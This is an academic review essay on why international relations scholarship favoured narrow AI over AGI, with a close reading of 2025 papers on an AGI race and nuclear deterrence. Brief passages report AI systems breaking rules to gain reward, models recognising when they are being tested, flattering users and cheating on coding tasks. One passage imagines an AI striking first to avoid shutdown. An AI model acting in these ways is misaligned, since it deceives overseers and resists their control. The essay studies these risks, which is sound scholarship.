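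A keyword search can find the articles, but people need to read them. Garcia's essay contains the term "artificial general intelligence" and is not about it. For each text, the readers would record three things:

- **System:** narrow, general-purpose, AGI, superintelligence, or not specified.
- **Use:** what people or states do with the AI, such as weapons, propaganda, trade or research.
- **Time horizon:** existing systems and those under development, a stated period ahead, or no date.

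Two people should code each text without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of texts they agree on would be a poor check if most of the research is about narrow AI. If each coder labels 90% of the texts "narrow" at random, they will still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the coders agree on 90% of the texts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. That is only moderate agreement, and the coders would need clearer rules.

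Researchers could estimate the share of articles about narrow AI from a random sample. If 170 out of 200 articles were about narrow AI, the true share would probably lie between 80% and 90%. The researchers would need to decide beforehand what share counts as "overwhelmingly". They would also need a rule for counting collections. The 2024 forum is one publication in a database but contains four essays. *Computer Says, "War"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue with 13 other articles, all on how AI affects decisions to go to war. If every article counts separately, one such project could noticeably change the result for its year.

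### The codes applied to eleven texts

Four of the texts below are the essays from the 2024 forum, and Horowitz, Zweibelson, Carayannis and Draper, and Rendall and colleagues have already come up. The other three are new here. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019) covers drone swarms, early-warning systems and the danger that Russia or China might use nuclear weapons early if they thought AI had helped the United States locate those weapons. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which is about military automation, Lindsay points out that commercial success with AI may be a poor guide to combat, because companies can train it on plentiful data in orderly markets, while wars are rare and chaotic. Weisiger's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asks how AGI would affect international security if it came, without predicting whether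 it is near.

| Text | System | Use | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2018 | Narrow | Military power | About 20 years |
| *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* | Narrow | Weapons, nuclear stability | Existing and developing systems |
| Carayannis and Draper | Superintelligence | War, a peace treaty | No date |
| *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* | Not specified | Military automation | Existing systems |
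| Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen, in the forum | Narrow, mainly autonomous weapons | Warfare | No date |
| Baele, in the forum | General-purpose | Propaganda | Existing and developing systems |
| Payne, in the forum | General-purpose | Strategic decisions | Existing and developing systems |
| Garcia, in the forum | Not specified | Governance, inequality | No date |
| Weisiger | AGI | Military advantage | No date |
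| Zweibelson | AGI | Strategy and war | Ten years or less |
| Rendall and colleagues | AGI and superintelligence | War, arms races, loss of control | A few decades or sooner |

These proportions don't represent the field, because several of the texts were included for their focus on AGI. The exercise is more useful for testing the codes. Three of the eleven texts are about narrow AI, but the number rises to seven if "narrow" means everything short of AGI, as some authors use the word. Published counts of the same articles could therefore differ widely unless they put general-purpose models and unspecified systems in their own categories.

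The two essays on general-purpose models also show why reviews need to code the type of system separately from its use. Baele's argument is only about producing fakes, while Payne's depends on a system that might discuss strategy, read intentions and connect other systems.

Ten of the eleven texts are mainly about war or military power, including all four on AGI or superintelligence. In this small set, at least, the texts on general AI share the military bias that Sticher criticized. Research on AGI also doesn't always look further ahead than research on narrow AI. Horowitz studied narrow AI and looked about twenty years ahead, while Zweibelson expects AGI within ten.

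## Why scholars held back from general AI

Horowitz explained why he left AGI out of his 2018 article, but few authors explain why they left a topic out. Evidence about other IR scholars therefore has to come from their debates about how to study AI, where they state their reasons, and from what governments, editors and funders wanted. The influence of these groups mostly has to be inferred.

The most useful debate took place at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. In November 2023 it invited ten international relations scholars to discuss whether their discipline needed new theory to understand AI. In 2024 the *RUSI Journal* published short essays by five scholars on much the same question.

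### The RUSI debate

Hüsch, in *RUSI Disruptive Technologies Workshop Report*, summarised the 2023 discussion without saying who held which view. The ten scholars placed themselves at widely varying points on a line between "no new framework needed" and "new framework needed". Some thought existing theories described parts of AI's impact but did not deal with a machine that does mental work and affects political decisions. One wanted to move away from describing AI as an arms race between great powers, which leaves out smaller states and the companies that build AI. Others thought IR already had suitable tools, such as the theory of organisational reputation, which helps explain why government agencies regulate disruptive inventions.

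One participant thought AI had far more in common with earlier inventions than most writing on it implied. Hüsch adds that this applied to AI in its current form and could in theory change if AGI were developed. So a scholar could think the old theories were adequate for the AI of 2023 and have no view on whether they would apply to AGI.

The journal essays had a similar starting point. In *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI was transformative enough to require rethinking international relations, or whether the hype would fade. They also asked whether academic debate could keep up with the technology well enough to help policymakers.

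Watts, an invited speaker at the workshop, urged caution in *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*. A cautious scholar can still study AGI while stating every assumption openly. Schwarz's *On the Transformative Power of AI in/for International Relations* discusses AI's power to transform both world politics and the discipline that studies it. A workshop participant gave one reason the discipline might have to change. States controlled the development of nuclear weapons, but companies control that of AI, and much IR theory assumes that states are the actors that matter.

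Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, argues that existing theories can explain much about AI. Realists, who study how states compete for power and security, can apply the security dilemma and the balance of power to AI. Liberal theorists can ask how international institutions might make AI development more open and give governments a place to consult one another. Critical theorists already write about racial bias in the data that AI learns from and about the extraction of data from poorer countries. Burton thinks these theories apply to AI because people always use technology within social and political systems, which scholars already know a good deal about.

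He thought the theories were still incomplete. He wrote that AI scholars should spend as much time reading computer science journals as IR ones. His example was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Computer scientists have studied the technique at length, but he found almost nothing on its political causes and consequences. He expected IR to stagnate and become less useful to policymakers unless there was more work across disciplines.

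If Burton is right, a lack of theory can't be why scholars neglected AGI, because they could have applied the theories they had. Rendall and colleagues apply one of these, the security dilemma. They imagine people who fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, and an AI that expects people to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

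### The comparison with early writing on cyberwar

Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen gave a more specific reason for caution in their 2024 forum essay. They thought IR scholars writing about AI were repeating the mistakes of early cyberwar scholars, who reasoned from the technical features of computer networks with little evidence of what states were doing with them. That early work helped spread phrases such as "cyber Pearl Harbor", and Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen worried that "killer robots" would become the equivalent for AI.

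Some early conclusions about cyberwar proved wrong. Scholars and military writers thought that victims would struggle to identify an attacker, which would encourage attacks. Later research found that investigators can often trace the source, though it may take a lot of time and money. Most experts also thought of the threat as attacks on networks, and few recognised online information warfare as a danger until after Russia's campaign against the American political process in 2014–16.

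Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen's criticism cannot explain a preference for narrow AI, because most of the work they criticised was about narrow AI. They found exaggeration in writing on deepfakes, autonomous weapons and malicious software. They also questioned how far assumptions about narrow AI would apply to more autonomous systems. They recommended studying the institutions and social conflicts that shape how people build and adopt AI, which scholars of general AI could also do.

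Lindsay argues that talk of cyber threats exaggerated the danger of catastrophic warfare and gave too little attention to espionage, which was less dramatic and much more common. He sees similar incentives to exaggerate AGI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that people used nuclear weapons as a comparison for earlier technologies that do no direct physical damage, even when scholars found the comparison misleading.

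Still, the history of cyberwar also shows the risk of looking only at familiar uses. Experts were slow to see information warfare coming because they had formed their idea of a cyber threat before social media changed how people got their news.

### No cases and no agreed definition

Scholars say the lack of cases discourages them from studying general AI. According to Hüsch, workshop participants repeatedly discussed whether researchers should study AI's present effects or largely speculative long-term risks. Some doubted that IR theory should try to predict anything, since the past and present were difficult enough.

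Scholars have no agreed case of AGI to study, so this explanation for why they held back is factually sound. But international relations scholars have written about nuclear war between nuclear powers for decades without a case of one. Horowitz wrote about narrow military AI when, by his own account, no use of it yet amounted to a military innovation. Nuclear scholars had a bomb whose effects physicists could measure, while nobody can yet test an AGI that way. The lack of cases makes research on AGI harder and less certain, but does not rule it out.

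The lack of general AI systems to study became a weaker reason for holding back after 2022. Researchers can observe how general-purpose models behave and how governments adopt them, although this doesn't show how AGI would change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from August 2026 of AI systems that knowingly broke rules while pursuing a reward. They also cite evidence that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them.

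Scholars have also found a way to study AGI without cases. Weisiger writes that a scholar of international security is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and asks what would follow if it came. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, then uses "informed speculation" based on the history of competition between the United States and China. This approach avoids the disputes about forecasts that troubled Horowitz, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about what AGI could do, and readers cannot yet check those assumptions.

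Another stated reason for holding back is that superintelligence lacks a definition. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define it if people cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk.

Their reply addresses how likely the threat is, but Fearon's question is also about how to study it. Scholars who do not know what a superintelligence could do will struggle to say whether it could find a submarine. His objection applies less to AGI, because people know what capable humans can do. Respondents to forecasting surveys have answered questions about AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks, even if they did not all picture the same thing.

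Research on autonomous weapons grew into a large literature despite disagreement over definitions. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen point out that "autonomous" might refer to choosing a target, choosing how to attack it or deciding to attack at all. Definitions of AGI vary more, but an author can choose one and say so, and several standards have been published since 2022.

A vague definition does cause trouble when an author never settles on one meaning. Lindsay found that a posthumous book co-written by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, predicted that AI would determine world order and also destabilise it. It said leaders would be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines would kill with great precision. Some of these predictions could be true in different places or at different times, but Lindsay is right that a theory compatible with every outcome cannot explain why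 one happened rather than another.

### Distrust of company claims

The reason scholars state most forcefully is suspicion of the motives behind talk of long-term risks. At the RUSI workshop, participants asked who was circulating information about these risks and what those people were trying to sell. Technology companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and one participant said these companies often decide what counts as AI.

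Burton calls the problem securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a grave threat to justify special measures. He argues that talk of existential threats from general AI and superintelligence serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for military AI projects. Lindsay points out that the companies calling for safety rules might benefit if the rules held back new competitors. Defence contractors can also use the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory to sell weapons.

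*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gave two examples of how talk of superintelligence could help a company. The voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which left out the products they were selling. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress that year, he talked about future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

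Even scholars who take superintelligence seriously share some of this distrust. Rendall and colleagues think much of the talk of an AI race with China comes from lobbying by the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

A company's stake in a claim about AGI is a good reason not to take its word for it, but the claim may still be true. Many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI had no ties to the industry. If companies do exaggerate their claims about AGI, independent research on it becomes more valuable.

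Scholars have had more reason for distrust since 2022 because more money is at stake. Lindsay quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in US data centres will total $3 trillion by 2029. Scholars also depend less on what companies tell them, because they can use the models themselves and read tests by outside groups such as METR. O'Shaughnessy's political points have held up better than the technical ones. In 2023 it seemed that rapid progress in AI would need new breakthroughs to continue, and that large investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off. Models have since improved greatly, so a scholar who set AGI aside because of the technical weaknesses of 2023 needs a new argument.

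### Demand for research on autonomous weapons

Governments may also have drawn scholars towards narrow AI by asking for help with autonomous weapons. This is an inference, because scholars describe the focus on weapons but do not attribute it to government demand.

Debates about autonomous weapons are a plausible reason that international relations (IR) scholars narrowed their view of AI. Diplomats were discussing these weapons under a United Nations convention, campaigners wanted a ban, and the European Parliament passed a resolution on them in 2018. Baele and Bukhari found that most of the effort to assess AI's effect on international relations had focused on warfare. They also note that the first attempts to think about AI and IR, in the early 1990s, were much broader, so the discipline must have narrowed its view at some point. But IR scholars have always studied war, and many might have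 begun with weapons even without these debates.

Official demand changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared. O'Shaughnessy recorded that by September 2023 superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Officials were less interested in the danger of losing control of it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025 and tended to dismiss such concerns as speculative.

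Scholars could no longer say that governments had no interest in AGI, though it was easier to interest governments in winning a race than in the danger that it might end badly for everyone. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study for Britain's defence and foreign ministries, argues that debate too often favours prominent issues, such as autonomous weapons or AGI, at the expense of others. This suggests that AGI was already getting a lot of attention in policy circles. Even so, people could talk about AGI constantly while researchers published little on it.

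### Journals and what editors reward

Scholars who wanted to publish on AGI had few suitable IR journals to choose from. Lynn-Jones, a longtime editor of the Harvard-based journal *International Security*, describes the options in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*. Lynn-Jones considers *International Security* essentially the only academic journal in the field that combines peer review, in which other experts assess an article before publication, with advice on current policy. *Foreign Affairs* and *Survival* publish policy arguments without peer review. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and the *Journal of Peace Research* favour quantitative work and do not focus on current security issues.

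An article on AGI fits these categories badly. It has no data for the quantitative journals, and its subject may look too remote for a magazine about current affairs. *International Security* is perhaps the closest fit, but its editors expect extensive documentation as well as theory. This is an inference from the journals' stated preferences, and nobody appears to have shown that editors rejected good papers on AGI.

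Career incentives may also have discouraged work on general AI. Lynn-Jones writes that an article can serve as an "audition" for a government post. In 2018 an ambitious scholar would probably have impressed officials more with a paper on drones than with one on superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues say policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction.

Slow publication is easier to see. The essay by Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen refers to the first three years of the 2020s but came out in 2024. Such delays did more damage as models began to change more quickly. Authors have found ways around them. Rendall and colleagues' paper of October 2026 cites news articles from mid-September and more than a dozen works that it lists as unpublished. Slow journals therefore help explain why so much research on AGI appeared elsewhere, but they do not explain well why a scholar would not write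 it at all.

### Separate communities and funders

Research on advanced AI developed largely outside international relations (IR). E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* says that people who study existential risk and those who study IR have remained "fundamentally disjointed". Most discussion of the subject took place in philosophy and in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky has complained that few IR scholars study the threat from AI.

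Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined a similar divide in AI policy research as a whole. Some researchers concentrated on near-term problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on the long-term effects of much more capable AI. The authors suggested several causes:

- **Uncertainty:** researchers differ over how probable a danger must be before it deserves attention.
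- **Evidence:** they disagree about whether faults in today's systems are small versions of the problems that advanced AI would cause.
- **Usefulness:** some doubt that research done now will still apply once the technology and the political situation have changed.

Stix and Maas called their list an indicative sketch and recommended interviews or surveys to improve it. They also thought people might be overstating the divide. Surveillance, automation and military AI are present-day concerns that could become more disruptive as AI improves, so both groups have reason to study them. But believing that there are two camps can create a real divide if researchers stop reading or working with people they place in the other camp.

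Money probably helped to keep the communities apart, though this is also an inference. The history of *International Security* shows how funding can build a field. The Ford Foundation endowed the Harvard centre that houses the journal's editorial staff, and one of the centre's early aims was to train specialists in arms control. The endowment helped to pay for editors, and the centre gave fellowships to many political scientists. The published record shows no comparable institution supporting IR research on AGI in the 2010s.

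By 2025 the separation was weakening. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative commissioned the essays that became Kreps and colleagues' collection. This gave an invitation and a publisher to authors who might not have chosen to write about AGI. Rendall and colleagues' paper also suggests change, since Rendall has published in an IR journal and Dung in philosophy journals. Lack of contact is a good explanation for why scholars held back from general AI in the 2010s, but it explains much less of their reluctance in 2026.

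### Was the narrow focus right?

One good reason for the narrow focus is that time and money are limited. O'Shaughnessy acknowledged that governments could in theory deal with both present and hypothetical problems, but in practice they have to choose, and so do researchers. Narrow systems were already changing surveillance and war, and scholars could check claims about them against events. Someone who studied drone guidance in 2018 was better prepared to explain the war in Ukraine than someone who studied superintelligence.

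Lindsay also lists ordinary dangers that deserve more study. Leaders may overestimate their automated weapons and start wars they cannot win with AI. Officers may grow dependent on AI and lose skills, and disappointment with the technology could set off a financial crisis. None of these dangers requires AGI, and many could arise while it is being developed.

The case for holding back is weaker when it depends on AGI being impossible. Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and puts the chance of its arriving by 2041 at about zero. He argues that computers cannot make the commitments to people and institutions that judgement depends on. But an AI without such commitments could still design a better submarine detector or find faults in an enemy's networks. If one country had such a system and its rivals did not, the balance of power could shift even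 if people still made every political decision.

A participant in the RUSI workshop offered a better rule from research on space technology, which was to "look away from the shiny stuff" and follow mass investment and mass adoption. In 2018 that was a good reason to study narrow AI. Since then the investment has gone into general-purpose models, and hundreds of millions of people use them, so following the same rule now means studying general AI. RUSI's *Reimagining Geopolitics in the Age of AI* likewise urged readers to look beyond the technology's immediate uses.

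The main objection to waiting is that policy may be set in the meantime. Stix and Maas argued that a new field of policy is flexible at first, but that ideas and interests become fixed, and a chance to influence them may pass. They pointed to the technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists worked out together how such defences could upset nuclear deterrence, and persuaded officials before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the defences in 1972.

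Early research can also entrench bad ideas. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen think early concepts of cyberwar helped organise institutions such as US Cyber Command but obscured the threat of information warfare. That is a reason to do the research carefully and revise it. O'Shaughnessy's warning about costly policies, such as licences for training AI or tighter limits on chip exports, is mainly a warning about governments acting on poor evidence. Without independent research, those governments would have to rely even more on AI companies.

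Research on AGI may need to start long before AGI arrives. Lynn-Jones found that officials rarely read an article and quickly adopt its advice. More often, they absorb ideas as students and use them years later in government. If someone reads an article at 22 and reaches a senior post at 40, the article takes 18 years to influence policy. At that pace, research meant to guide officials through the arrival of AGI in 2040 would have needed to be on reading lists in 2022.

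## Papers on the AGI race from RAND and Perry World House, 2025

On September 24, 2025, RAND and Perry World House published five papers on what a race to build AGI would do to international security. In them, established IR scholars wrote directly about AGI. James Fearon is one of the field's best-known theorists of why wars start. Sarah Kreps, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are political scientists who study military technology and arms control. Karl Mueller, who wrote about deterring attacks on AI projects, is a defence analyst at RAND. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, was the only contributor from AI policy.

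RAND used gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to help fund its part of the project. IR research on AGI therefore had financial backing that it seems to have lacked in the 2010s. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, includes the collection in a survey of recent, widely cited works.

### Five papers without a shared definition

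The editors did not ask for a particular definition of AGI, racing or stability, and the definitions differ a good deal between papers.

| Author | Meaning of AGI | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans by itself in many fields | In 15 to 30 years |
| Brundage | Avoids relying on the term; expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
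| Fearon | Anything from today's language models to superintelligence | Argument does not depend on a date |
| Mueller | AI that does many complex tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Vaynman and Volpe | AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |

A 2025 chatbot counts as AGI in Fearon's paper but as narrow AI in Vaynman and Volpe's, so the authors can appear to disagree about AGI when they are describing different systems. Different timelines cause similar confusion. Kreps worries about a long wait for AGI, while Brundage forecast that it would arrive very soon.

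It would be a mistake to treat the number of authors who think AGI is dangerous as a measure of expert opinion. Readers can still compare the authors' reasons if they check which kind of AI each reason applies to.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Some writers expect superintelligence to make nuclear weapons useless. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the idea as an AI using sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

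Fearon begins his reply with what nuclear weapons changed. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that the size of the explosion matters less than the ability the weapons give a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion.

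Fearon writes that war between major powers used to resemble wrestling because size and strength mattered so much. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Even if AGI made one country vastly richer than its rivals, that country still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

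AGI could change this only if it made a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real enemy. A national air traffic system is also complex, but engineers can watch it run every day and correct its faults. AGI could simulate a nuclear strike, but the simulation would depend on assumptions that no one could check, so the attacker would not know how likely the real strike was to work.

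The defender could make the job harder. It could build decoys, which also make it more difficult to combine data from many sensors into one accurate picture. It could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy. It could isolate its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes to protect its orders. A general could also choose between two plans by tossing a coin in private, and even a superintelligence could not predict the choice.

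Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can launch them alongside many decoys. It can also attack without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

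A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how confident an attacker would need to be. A first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than V:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker bears either way. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. With a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth at least 9,100 to justify the strike. With a 50% chance, it would have to be worth 1,020, still more than the damage from retaliation. At 99%, a prize of about 20 would be enough. An AI that raised the odds from 10% to 50% would be a major military achievement but would leave deterrence largely intact.

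The paper containing this formula reaches a very different conclusion about AGI. It assumes that the first state to get AGI would dominate every other state in all domains, which removes the threat of retaliation. Fearon argues that the country that lost the race would still have its missiles.

Fearon expects AGI to affect conventional warfare. It could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or disputed land that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to keep. He is particularly concerned about American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But he guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers once several states had it, because advancing troops have to expose themselves to more accurate fire.

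### Could cheaper weapons or faster research defeat the countermeasures?

Fearon's countermeasures work only if a country can afford them and build them in time. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) questions whether a country could do so. Defending against missiles currently costs more than building them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by automating engineering. A country with a large AI lead might then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

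Pimpale also points out that a first strike and missile defence can work together, whereas Fearon mostly considers them separately. A country with good defences doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon on the ground, which makes the attacker's task easier, but perhaps not easy enough. Suppose an enemy has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys 95% of them, and the defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of the ten that remain. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 65%.

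The evidence on costs is too weak to support the argument. Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example, however, the interceptor falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, a tenfold cut would also require large savings in production. Pimpale expects some, because production employs engineers too and some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. These savings are plausible, but the accounts don't establish them. Pimpale also doesn't explain how to defend against the smuggled bomb.

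Time may be a bigger problem for Fearon's argument than money. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 that would produce a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned new missile submarines, and they might already be easy to find. This is only an illustration, and a rival with similar AI could speed up its own research on hiding submarines. The danger is greatest if one country keeps a large lead for years, which is also when Fearon's confidence seems least justified.

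Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that a rival can find hidden weapons could weaken nuclear deterrence. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a leading power might strike early if it expected others to develop effective missile defences. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fears could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Fearon accepts that fear could be dangerous in a crisis and that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring risks, so his argument is a better reason not to attack than to expect peace.

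### Are hard-to-imagine threats improbable?

Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is correct but partly misses his argument. They suggest that he uses the difficulty of defining superintelligence to discount its dangers, and they make the point while discussing AI that escapes human control. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. He raises the difficulty of definition to ask what a superintelligence could *not* do.

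He has a good reason for this. If someone can answer every countermeasure by assuming AGI has another power, the discussion becomes "Calvinball", the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. A government could not then tell a useful defence from a useless one.

But the reply exposes a weakness in Fearon's argument. Some of the limits he describes would apply to any intelligence, such as the impossibility of predicting a coin toss without information about it. Others depend on what he can imagine. He does not see how an AI could be sure of stopping every smuggled bomb, but a superintelligence might find a way. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

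That comparison is a reason to be less confident in deterrence, but not to expect it to fail. The same is true of their example of viruses, which shows that an unimagined danger can be real, but not how often such dangers are real. Fearon's argument is strong for AI that roughly matches capable people but much weaker for superintelligence, although he applies it to both. He also concludes that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution, which is firmer than the "not likely" he uses elsewhere.

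### The dangers that worry Fearon more

Fearon thinks AGI's worst effects on security would probably come from weapons of mass destruction in the hands of individuals and small groups. States that have biological weapons hesitate to use them because an enemy might respond in kind and a disease could spread to their own people. A small group that wants mass death may have neither concern. He writes that if AGI enabled anyone to design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

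Doubting that AGI could help a superpower carry out a first strike is consistent with worrying that it could help a terrorist, because a first strike fails if even a few weapons survive, whereas one terrorist group can succeed after many others have failed. Fearon recognises that producing and spreading a chemical or biological agent on a large scale is difficult, and that the scale makes the work easier for the authorities to detect. A disease that spreads by itself would avoid much of this difficulty, but experts disagree about whether AI could help someone design one.

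His other main concern is mass subversion, meaning propaganda that makes people distrust one another and their governments. He expects more division, which would make it harder for a society to act together, including on problems caused by AI, but he doubts that AGI could persuade a whole country to believe whatever the AGI's owner wanted. Social media was already dividing people, so it is difficult to say how much AGI would add.

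The United States and China might cooperate against terrorists' use of AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks this would be harder than nuclear cooperation, because the same biological research could also bring enormous benefits and forbidden work would be hard to detect. He is even less hopeful about cooperation against propaganda.

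### Kreps and Brundage on the speed of the race

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Faster progress would shorten this period. Once AGI arrives, it could help governments avoid mistakes by simulating a crisis, for example estimating how a rival would interpret a blockade. If both sides used similar simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences while disagreeing about everything else.

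Kreps recommends speed, but her argument also depends on enough openness for governments and rival companies to see test results, the scale of training or other signs of progress. She admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it.

Her main historical example is a problem for her argument. She describes the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises came after the atomic bomb, and the two governments became safer partly through later measures, such as the hotline they set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If AGI followed the same pattern, reaching it sooner would only start the dangerous years sooner. More accurate forecasts could also frighten a government that learned its rival would soon be much stronger, and it might see a reason to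 attack first.

Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors skip precautions to get ahead. He notes that outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures could explain part of the change, but he argues that companies should then also have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding tools cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

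Brundage expects governments to face the same temptation. He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another and escalate before people can intervene. He also fears an attack to stop a rival's progress, a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack, and an AI that people can no longer control. His evidence comes from companies competing for customers. It is good evidence that competition can shorten testing, but weaker evidence of what armed forces would do, since they have their own procedures and more reason to fear a faulty weapon.

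Kreps and Brundage both want better ways to monitor the computing power that AI developers use. The main disagreement is over whether openness and care can survive a race. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would remove the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

Researchers could test parts of this disagreement now. For each major model, they could record how long outsiders had to test it and how much its developer published, then compare models released when a rival was close behind with those released when the developer had a comfortable lead. Shorter testing times and less disclosure when a rival was close behind would support Brundage. Analysts could also record predictions of what a rival's next model would do and check them after its release. If the predictions became more accurate as progress accelerated, that would support Kreps.

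Counting faults would need more care because people give better models harder and more varied work, so accidents might increase even if companies were just as careful as before. Researchers should therefore look at faults that ordinary testing could have found. Both authors might be right, because governments could understand their rivals' AI quite well while everyone's AI became less safe.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that does not depend on settling this argument. They think the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their approach would be useful at any speed, though a very fast race would leave little time to prepare.

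### Vaynman and Volpe's cartel

Arms control agreements usually need inspections. Vaynman and Volpe examine what inspectors would have to see, which depends mostly on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely a country uses the technology.

Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology occupies a small part of the economy and the armed forces. AI is much harder to inspect. The same software might manage a company's deliveries or an army's supplies, and farmers' drones could become reconnaissance drones with few changes. To be sure that a system was civilian, inspectors might need to examine its code, training data and use, which would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Because an inspection thorough enough to catch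 cheating would reveal too much, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

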